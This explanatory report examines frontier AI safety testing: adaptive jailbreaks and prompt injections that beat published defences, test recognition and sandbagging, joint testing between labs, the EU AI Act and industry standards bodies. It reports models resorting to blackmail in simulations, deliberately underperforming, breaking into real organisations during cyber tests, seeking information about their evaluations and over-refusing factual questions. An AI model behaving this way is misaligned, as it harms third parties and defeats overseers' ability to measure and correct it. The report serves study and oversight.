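*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference tailoring attacks to each defence makes. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their developers had mostly tested these defences on fixed lists of attacks, or on general-purpose automated attacks that used little computing power. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose a method they expected to work against it, then tuned that method. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search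 and human attackers. In each method, the attacker tries some inputs, scores the results, keeps the most promising inputs and tries again.

Adaptive attacks defeated all 12 defences tested and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. The successful attacks were checked by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring system.

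Two of the defences are meant to keep an AI agent from following instructions hidden in outside text. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The defences were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from the attacker. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

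These figures do not predict how often attacks on a commercial product will succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They also tested each defence alone, while large developers combine several. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two such combined systems, but it left out adaptive attacks, and AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Layers seem to make attacks take more effort, but these results give no reason to think that layers stop a determined attacker.

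Defenders can adapt too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a system that government testers built to improve attacks automatically. The system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic then used to strengthen its safeguards. Such testing imitates what attackers will do after release, and a company that runs its own product can keep responding to them. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so a test result for an open model has to hold up against every attack invented later.

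### The system changes after the test

Developers often update a model after they release it, so test results for the earlier version may not hold for the new one. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a version that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI, the results of its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

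A new tool can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports on pilot tests in which Anthropic had the model operate a computer through its graphical interface. The model helped with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer when people only exchanged text with it. Anthropic concluded that its usual safety training probably works less well in this setting. It got similar results from the previous model, Opus 4.5, so a text-only test would have overstated the safety of both models.

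Conversations can also run longer in use than in tests. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that open models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time on the first turn, much as in single-message benchmarks, but that sustained pressure exposed failures those benchmarks miss. Most existing multi-turn tests use scripts of three to ten turns, whereas the paper cites reported cases of harm involving chatbots, one of which developed over six weeks and another over several months.

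Long tests find more failures than short ones partly because each extra turn, like each extra attempt, gives a model another chance to fail. With an independent 1% risk of failure on every turn, about 39% of 50-turn conversations would contain a failure even if the safeguards never weakened. To find out whether they do weaken, testers need the failure rate at each turn among conversations that have had no failure so far. If that rate rises, the conversation itself is weakening the safeguards. Either way, a single-turn score understates the risk for someone who talks to a chatbot every day.

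Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues against relying on single prompts and refusal rates. Its recommendations are based on the company's experience rather than an experiment, so there is no result for others to try to repeat. Anthropic observes that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

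Anthropic recommends tests in which a second AI model plays the user and reacts to the replies, so the conversation can differ on each run. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which someone planning a romance scam gradually presents it as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, so graders assess the whole conversation and fail it if any reply was inappropriate. This method is more realistic than a fixed script, but the simulated user can be no more persistent or inventive than the model playing it.

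A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counted refusals, but it would leave a person in crisis without help. Anthropic therefore wants testers to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In biology and cybersecurity, the company expects a model to help with the legitimate part of a request and leave out details that would make harm easier.

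Agents are even harder to test because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a system, and then to testing several interacting agents, adds many more sources of variation. Success on one scenario may also carry over poorly to others. Anthropic found that models resorted to blackmail in simulated office scenarios, and later reported substantial progress on those scenarios. But when it tried a wide range of new simulated settings, it again found concerning behaviour. The training may have taught the models something general about blackmail, but it had not made them reliable in every situation where an agent could do harm.

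A model's instructions can greatly change how it behaves. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer describes giving Claude 4 Opus standing instructions which implied that the year was 2028 and that the model was a misaligned superintelligence. The model played the part fully. This was done for fun and was not a controlled test, but real users and businesses also write standing instructions, and developers cannot see all of them in advance.

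Developers can retest a product after a few large changes, such as a new model or a new way of controlling a computer, but they can't test every possible version. Ten optional tools, each switched on or off, already give 1,024 versions. Developers have to choose which ones to test, and anyone relying on the result needs to know which ones they chose.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, just as people usually drive more carefully during a driving test. The test will then understate how often the model misbehaves. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A model may state in its reply or its written reasoning that it is probably in a test, or it may show signs of recognition only in its internal activity.

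A model may also deliberately show less ability in a test than it has, which is often called sandbagging or strategic underperformance. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's concern that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to underperform. In either case, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities would understate what the model can do.

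Models appear to recognize tests more often than they used to. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the share of test transcripts showing awareness of a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The most detailed figures from 2026 come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of the model's transcripts in an automated audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

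The 20.6% and 43% figures do not form a trend. For the later figure, an automated investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored the investigator's findings. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness appear connected to a concrete choice the model made. The method may detect recognition that the model never puts into words, but it may also indicate a connection where none exists.

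Even if correct, the 43% figure would not show how the model's behaviour differs in real use. The affected choice could be trivial. Awareness of being tested could also make behaviour worse, since a model that treats its victims as fictional may do things in a simulation that it would refuse to do to real people. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

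Comparing transcripts in which a model is aware of being tested with those in which it isn't wouldn't establish whether awareness changes its behaviour. The most contrived scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the most tempting, so a difference in behaviour could come from the scenarios instead. Anthropic's recommendations distinguish observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which examine whether a particular change altered its behaviour.

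A causal test of awareness would keep the task the same and randomly vary the model's grounds for thinking that it is in a test. The effect to estimate is

P(harm | led to believe it is real) − P(harm | led to believe it is a test)

Researchers can vary a model's belief that it is being tested by adding or removing clues, editing its written reasoning, or altering its internal activity. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) takes the last approach. Researchers must also check that the change affected only this belief, since a clue that makes a scenario look real may also make it more confusing. Apollo Research and OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind and found that awareness of a test made covert behaviour rarer and unawareness made it more common. Test results for the models they studied were therefore somewhat too favourable.

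Some arithmetic indicates how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, recognises the test in 43% of them, and never misbehaves when it does. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 57%, where the rate is 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. In general, if r is the measured rate and a is the share of transcripts with awareness, the rate without awareness is at most

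r / (1 − a)

If the model recognised 43% of the scenarios as tests, the true rate is less than twice the measured rate. If it recognised 99%, the true rate could be 100 times the measured rate. These figures assume that the scenarios the model failed to recognise are otherwise like those it did recognise, and that the researchers noticed every case of awareness.

The second assumption is more worrying. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Business Standard reports that Anthropic admits it measures this awareness imperfectly. The company has tried to make tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts and supporting them with realistic infrastructure. It also plans to keep other arguments that do not depend on behaviour in tests.

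A model's own statements about its situation are weak evidence too. In one of Anthropic's 2026 evaluation incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took offensive action on the real internet while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence that it was not, and that the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive action. This suggests that, at least in this one transcript, the stated belief affected the model's behaviour less than someone reading only the original reasoning might have concluded.

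Evaluation awareness would be harmless if models behaved the same whether or not they recognised a test, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic encourages this property in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. However, confirming that a model has it requires the same causal tests, and a model that notices that researchers have altered the clues could pass those tests for the wrong reason.

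### Harms that appear only in wide use

Sociotechnical critics, who study technology together with the people and institutions that use it, object that safety tests usually examine only the model's output. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) argues that evaluators should also study how people interact with a system and how it affects society once many people use it. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* similarly distinguishes tests of what a model produces from tests of how it affects behaviour, decisions or other connected systems.

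The critics' case is strongest for harms that don't show up in any single conversation. Suppose ten employers screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. If their mistakes are independent, one good applicant in ten billion will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model and it always makes the same mistakes, one in ten will be rejected by all ten. A test at any one employer will find a 10% error rate in both cases, so detecting the difference requires following applicants from one employer to the next.

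Doshi and Hauser (2024) observed a milder version of this effect in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. About 300 people wrote very short stories, some with the help of ideas from a language model. Readers judged the assisted stories better on average, but those stories were also more alike. A red teamer who examined them one at a time would have seen the improvement and missed the similarity.

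Small effects on many people are just as hard to detect. If a chatbot shifted support for a policy from 50% to 51% among ten million users, 100,000 more of them would support it. Yet a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, and a tester reading transcripts might find nothing objectionable in any of them.

Red teamers can fairly reply that they never set out to find harms that appear only in wide use. That reply holds when developers present a red-team result as a finding about misuse or security, but not when they use it to support a general claim that the product is safe. The critics also have to show that AI caused the harms they describe, which can be hard because students' grades or workers' wages may change for many reasons.

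Field studies could supply some of that proof. A school district could introduce an AI tutor in randomly chosen schools a year before the rest, then compare how much pupils learn and how often they ask a teacher for help. A hospital could record how often doctors overrule a system's advice as they get used to it. Such studies compare outcomes with and without the system and last long enough for habits to change. They can also include people who never use the product but are affected by it, such as job applicants or patients. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* announces a $5 million programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing.

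The main weakness of a field study is that it takes time. The system may change twice before a year-long study ends, and people have to use the product, with whatever risks it carries, before researchers can learn anything. Releasing the product in stages would reduce both problems, because researchers could measure effects on the first users while a comparison group still exists and the company can still halt the release.

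### Tests that reached real systems

In several cyber evaluations in 2026, the test environment did not contain the model's actions, although testers who switch off a model's safeguards assume that it will. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. AISI had a similar failure in one of its evaluations.

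The incidents bear on what test scores mean as well as on whether the tests are safe to run. Anyone who reads a score as a measure of hacking skill assumes that the agent worked on the assigned task. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's agents became focused on solving the evaluation and tried to obtain information about it. An agent that obtains such information may score well for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. When testers describe an action as simulated, readers also have to trust that the testers knew where the simulation ended.

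These were failures of particular test environments, and testers can repair them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes to the company's containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators. Ryan reports that the company also temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, and that it now monitors web-search tests in real time. The known incidents do not show how often containment fails, because that would also require a count of the evaluations in which containment held.

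Better containment, however, makes it harder to reproduce the conditions of use. A sealed network has no live websites or people uninvolved in the test, and a capable model may infer from their absence that it is being tested. Testers can build more convincing imitations, but these cost money and will always be incomplete.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. The incidents later that summer gave testers a further reason for caution, because an evaluation of a highly capable agent can now cause the kind of harm it was meant to predict.

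## What shared best practices are and what following them shows

Every developer that tests a frontier model faces the same problems: judges make mistakes, small tests miss rare harms, and systems may behave differently after release. Since 2023, the large AI companies and several governments have worked together on some of these problems by agreeing on how to test and telling one another what they find. They often call the results "shared best practices", a phrase that covers five different things.

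| Kind of practice | Example | What a developer does to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Agreed names for three types of biology test | Uses the terms in the agreed sense |
| Procedural guidance | Six practices for safety evaluations, published in 2024 | Takes the recommended steps, or at least considers them |
| Exchange of vulnerabilities and incidents | An agreement among AI companies in March 2025 | Tells the others about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous abilities |
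| Joint testing | OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models in 2025 | Lets a rival test its models and tests the rival's in return |
| Formal standards and legal duties | Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act | Meets written requirements that an outsider can check |

A company can adopt the agreed terms and still test badly, or share every jailbreak it finds without having looked very hard. A company's claim to follow best practice therefore means little unless it says which practice it followed.

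### Agreeing on words

A dispute in June 2026 showed why common definitions matter. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, but there was no agreed scale for judging that claim. A week later, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, outsiders still did not know how severe the jailbreak was, or even whether it was a jailbreak. Transformer also cites a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House were developing common criteria for future cases. These would cover how far an attack got past the safeguards, which capabilities it exposed, and its practical consequences.

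The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, has published definitions of three types of test for biological risk: benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies, which often measure uplift. It also divides the making of a biological weapon into six steps, from forming the idea to amplifying the effects of an attack, so testers can specify which step a test covers.

With these labels, readers can see which methods developers have used. The Forum lists 18 public evaluations, of which 12 used benchmarks, six used red teaming and six used controlled studies (six evaluations combined two methods). That count would be impossible if developers called all three methods "red teaming". The Forum has also improved its wording by describing red teaming as adversarial, which its October 2023 definition did not do. But agreed definitions don't set a standard of quality, so a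 test made up of harmless prompts could still count as a benchmark.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum, which Meserole (2026) calls an "industry-supported non-profit". Its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. The list does not include xAI, which makes Grok, or any Chinese developer.

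The Forum's three tasks are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance research, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum also helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million with several philanthropic partners. According to the Forum's 2024 progress update, an outside organisation administers the fund, and the fund's first call for proposals was for new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of frontier models.

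The Forum mostly publishes short briefs and technical reports. After its paper on red teaming in October 2023, it published guidance on evaluations and on the contents of a company's safety framework in 2024. In 2025 it covered risk thresholds and capability assessments, as listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. Its 2026 publications include a February update on information-sharing and a May brief on incident reporting.

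Two Frontier Model Forum documents acknowledge that the field is unsettled. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* notes that current evaluations differ substantially in method, purpose and terminology. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on tests for dangerous abilities, states that best practices in some areas are still evolving.

### Six practices from 2024

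The Frontier Model Forum published its main procedural guidance on testing, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, on 31 July 2024. It drew the guidance from interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms and planned to include the views of outside researchers "where possible".

Three of the six practices concern the design of evaluations. Evaluators should involve experts in the risk they are testing for, test the whole system as well as the model, and consider measuring marginal risk, which is the danger a system adds beyond what people can already do without it. The Forum makes an exception for harms such as bias, where it may matter more whether the system is biased at all than whether it is worse than the alternatives.

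Two more practices concern how to run a test. Evaluators should word each task in several ways, because small changes in wording can greatly change a model's reply. They should also test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks, since either alone would miss some risks. Last, the Forum suggests publishing some of a test's prompts so that outsiders can check it, and withholding the rest to keep them out of training data and avoid spreading dangerous information.

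This is sensible advice, and several of the failures described in earlier sections came from ignoring it. However, a reader could measure almost none of it. For example, a developer could meet the advice to use several phrasings of each request by trying three or 3,000. The Forum's 2024 progress update mentions "how much testing is enough" as a decision evaluators often have to make, and the six practices leave that decision to them. A developer could follow all six and still run a test too small to detect the harm it was looking for.

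### Sharing jailbreaks in private

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks. Participation is voluntary, and the agreement focuses on large risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

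Such an exchange can help because attackers often try the same trick on several models. If one company discovers a new way to disguise requests for nerve agents, the others can test their own models against it before it becomes public. Without an agreement, each company would have to discover the trick on its own, and its lawyers might worry that talking to competitors would breach antitrust law. The companies spent about a year defining the scope of the exchange and setting up legal protections.

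Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that, by February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also worked through the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The Forum says the exchange has helped members make their models safer, but it does not say how many jailbreaks were shared or fixed, or how long the fixes took. It planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

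The full text of the agreement isn't public either. A comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that without it, outsiders cannot tell whether or how anyone would enforce the agreement. The commenter still thinks the Forum could be useful, since companies might be more willing to share sensitive safety research with one another than to publish it.

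Shared jailbreaks, like any fixed list of attacks, become a weaker test once members train their models to resist them. They are therefore more useful as starting points for new attacks than as a final test of a model's safety.

This kind of sharing differs from incident reporting, though companies may discuss the two together. Frontier Model Forum slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, describe incident reporting as a one-way process in which a company tells an authority about an incident within a set time. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum notes that a developer may also choose to brief a government on early red-teaming results, and calls for clearer legal protections to encourage this. In a voluntary exchange, a company can still decide what to mention, which an enforced reporting duty would not allow.

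### Two companies test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each company relaxed some outer safety filters for the other, and both tested through the public programming interface, so the results apply to the models and not to ChatGPT or the Claude app.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest test, a version of Claude without refusal training played the user and invented scenarios from 250 starting instructions. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another Claude model scored the results,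 usually with no indication of which model it was scoring.

OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including requests for bomb recipes and for advice on attacking sporting events. A direct request was usually enough if the model's standing instructions encouraged it to cooperate. All six models showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), although o3 showed less than the others. All six also sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so especially often.

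OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models on following instructions in the right order of priority, resisting jailbreaks, avoiding false statements and scheming. The models did very well when a user's request conflicted with the standing instructions. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and on tests of factual accuracy they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. These refusals avoided many false answers but made the models less useful.

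The exercise showed how test software can affect results. Bowman and colleagues had built their software for Claude and made OpenAI's models request tools by typing special text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. A model that does this may look harmless in a sabotage test only because it couldn't use the tools. In another test, which used the normal tool mechanism, Claude was much better at secret sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

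OpenAI's jailbreak test had a different fault, which lay in its automatic judge. The test put 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, to every model, and the judge scored the replies. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the judge. In one case, a simulated landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused and passed, while Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that apply to every applicant and the judge marked the reply as a failure. OpenAI found such errors for every model but more often for Claude, so they skewed the comparison.

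Another of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that human red teamers had developed against OpenAI's models. Claude outscored o3, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had adapted the attacks to Claude. Anthropic's methods also gave conflicting results. When a second automated auditor investigated each model 50 times, mostly in short conversations, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons. The examples of harmful behaviour are still good evidence that the models could behave that way, and some differences, such as GPT-4.1's greater tendency to help with misuse, were large and appeared in more than one test. Each company also published results in which the other's models did better, which eases the worry that rivals would look only for each other's failures. But the exercise could not have stopped a release, because it covered models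 that people were already using, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared.

Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They think publishing the test materials would scale better. Commercial rivalry is another obstacle. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month over an alleged breach of its terms of service. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That would solve the timing problem, but companies would have to show competitors their unreleased products.

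### Governments test the same model

Government institutes have tried a different kind of joint test, in which several teams test the same model and compare their methods. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In a pilot that month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The tests covered academic knowledge, abilities in several languages, and whether the model made up facts that were not in a text it was given. The institutes found that small differences in method, and in how a team optimised the model, could affect the results.

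If two competent institutes can get different scores for the same model, a developer subject to laws or contracts that rely on those scores might pass in one country and fail in another without any difference in safety. To prevent this, the teams have to agree on the model's settings, the number of tries and the scoring, in addition to publishing the prompts.

Singapore's institute led a second exercise in early 2025. Participants tested two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and a language model judged the replies. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, but so did the reliability of the automatic judge.

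A judge that makes more mistakes in one language than in another can distort comparisons between languages, just as it can between models. So the institutes recommended testing the judge's instructions more thoroughly and giving human reviewers clearer guidelines. They also wanted translations to fit the local culture, since a prompt about American identity documents may mean little to someone in Kenya even if it is translated correctly into Kiswahili.

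A third exercise, in 2025, examined AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The organisers said their main aim was to understand problems in the testing methods, not to compare the models. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint tests have so far done more to identify where methods differ than to certify any model, which is appropriate because the methods still differ so much.

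### When practice becomes law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, notes that California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. Computation is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

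The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. On the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and civil society. Its chapter on safety and security calls for evaluations that are internally valid and reproducible, with results that hold outside the test. It also calls for independent evaluators in many cases. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta declined.

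Under Article 55, a company may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard that supports a law. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers. This helps companies know in advance what the law requires, but it doesn't make a test more likely to find a flaw. The reference to the "state of the art" also directs regulators to what the best developers currently do, and practitioners in the field say their methods are immature.

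NIST's documents remain voluntary. Its 2024 profile on generative AI, a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk, recommends red teaming among many other measures. NIST released a second draft of guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models in January 2025 and a draft on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. Companies can also be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate shows that the company has certain procedures, not that any particular model resists attack. ISO and IEC were still working on a separate document about red teaming in 2025.

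Other governments are moving towards binding rules. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced plans to require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has published no draft law, start date or threshold.

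US proposals differ on what outside auditors would check. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares an Illinois bill, SB 315, with a draft federal bill from June 2026. Under the Illinois bill, auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The federal draft would also have them judge whether the company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks. The two members of Congress behind the federal draft later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety frameworks, model reports and incident reporting under federal law. But thezvi objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that the act doesn't require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level.

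### "The developer followed accepted practice"

Companies and regulators may be tempted to argue as follows:

1. The developer tested its model according to accepted practice.
2. Tests that follow accepted practice give reliable results.
3. Therefore, the developer's results are reliable.

People who use this argument often leave the second premise unstated. It would be true if someone had shown, for example, that testers who follow the practice usually find dangerous flaws that researchers have planted. For most practices in AI testing, nobody has published such evidence. The Forum's six practices are based on recommendations from experts at its member firms. Those experts' experience is some evidence that the advice is good, but it doesn't show how often the advice works.

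Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing evidence. Let d be the chance that a test following the practice finds a serious flaw if the model has one. Suppose that the test never reports a flaw that isn't there, and that before the test a reader thinks a flaw is as likely as not. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw anyway is

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

That chance falls from 50% to 9% if d is 90%, but only to 44% if d is 20%. The developer may have followed every step equally well in both cases, so the reader cannot tell from proof of conformity which figure to believe.

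A US appeals court faced a similar argument in a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost barges of coal in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually a reasonable guide to proper care but cannot be the final measure of it, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful precaution. By the same reasoning, competitors' use of fixed jailbreak lists does little to justify an AI developer's reliance on them.

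Following shared practices has some value. If a practice fixes the prompts, the settings, the number of tries and the judge, two developers' results become easier to compare, although the same judge can make more mistakes with one model than another. A practice that requires a minimum number of expert hours prevents a company from presenting an afternoon's work as a full exercise. A duty to document tests, like the one in Article 55, gives others a record to check, so they can discover later that the judge was wrong or that the testers never tried long conversations.

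All three benefits depend on how precise the practice is. General advice to use several kinds of prompts does not make results comparable and sets hardly any minimum for effort, though it may still produce a record if the developer has to write down what it did. So when a company claims to have followed best practice, readers should ask for the numbers the practice did not specify.

### Who writes the rules, and what they leave out

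Many of these practices come from the companies that will have to follow them. These companies may prefer tests they can already pass, or requirements smaller competitors can't afford. This concern became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

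Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body based on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The comparison is imperfect because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. The companies had at first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

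The new body would also set the criteria for which models need evaluation. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round, and that some people in the industry feared a new barrier to competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had a similar worry about Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging".

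Defenders of industry standards can reply that much of the expertise is inside the companies. Their staff know how the models were trained, see attacks on real products and have run more of these tests than almost anyone. Standards written without them might require tests that don't work. This is a good reason to involve the companies in writing the rules, but not to give them the final say over how much risk is acceptable. The EU's code shows one way to separate these roles, since independent experts drafted it and the companies commented. Government institutes have also acquired some of the expertise, and OpenAI itself singled them out as especially valuable for standardising evaluations.

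Another criticism is that companies share selectively. Members of the Forum can cite the existence of an exchange as evidence that they are responsible, while outsiders see neither the agreement nor its results. The usual reply is that publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and that details of a biology test could themselves be dangerous. That justifies keeping the attacks secret, but the Forum could still publish how many vulnerabilities its members shared in a year, what proportion the recipients fixed and how long the fixes usually took.

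Agreeing too early may also lock in weak methods. Once laws, contracts and software all refer to a particular test, it becomes hard to replace, and developers have a reason to improve their scores on it instead of the general safety of their models. A common method also gives everyone the same blind spots. Suppose three organisations test a model with different methods, each with a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw. If the methods fail independently, all three will miss the flaw 6.4% of the time. If all three use the same method and it always misses the same things, they will all miss it 40% of the time. Separate teams writing the same aircraft software had a similar problem when their programs failed on the same inputs.

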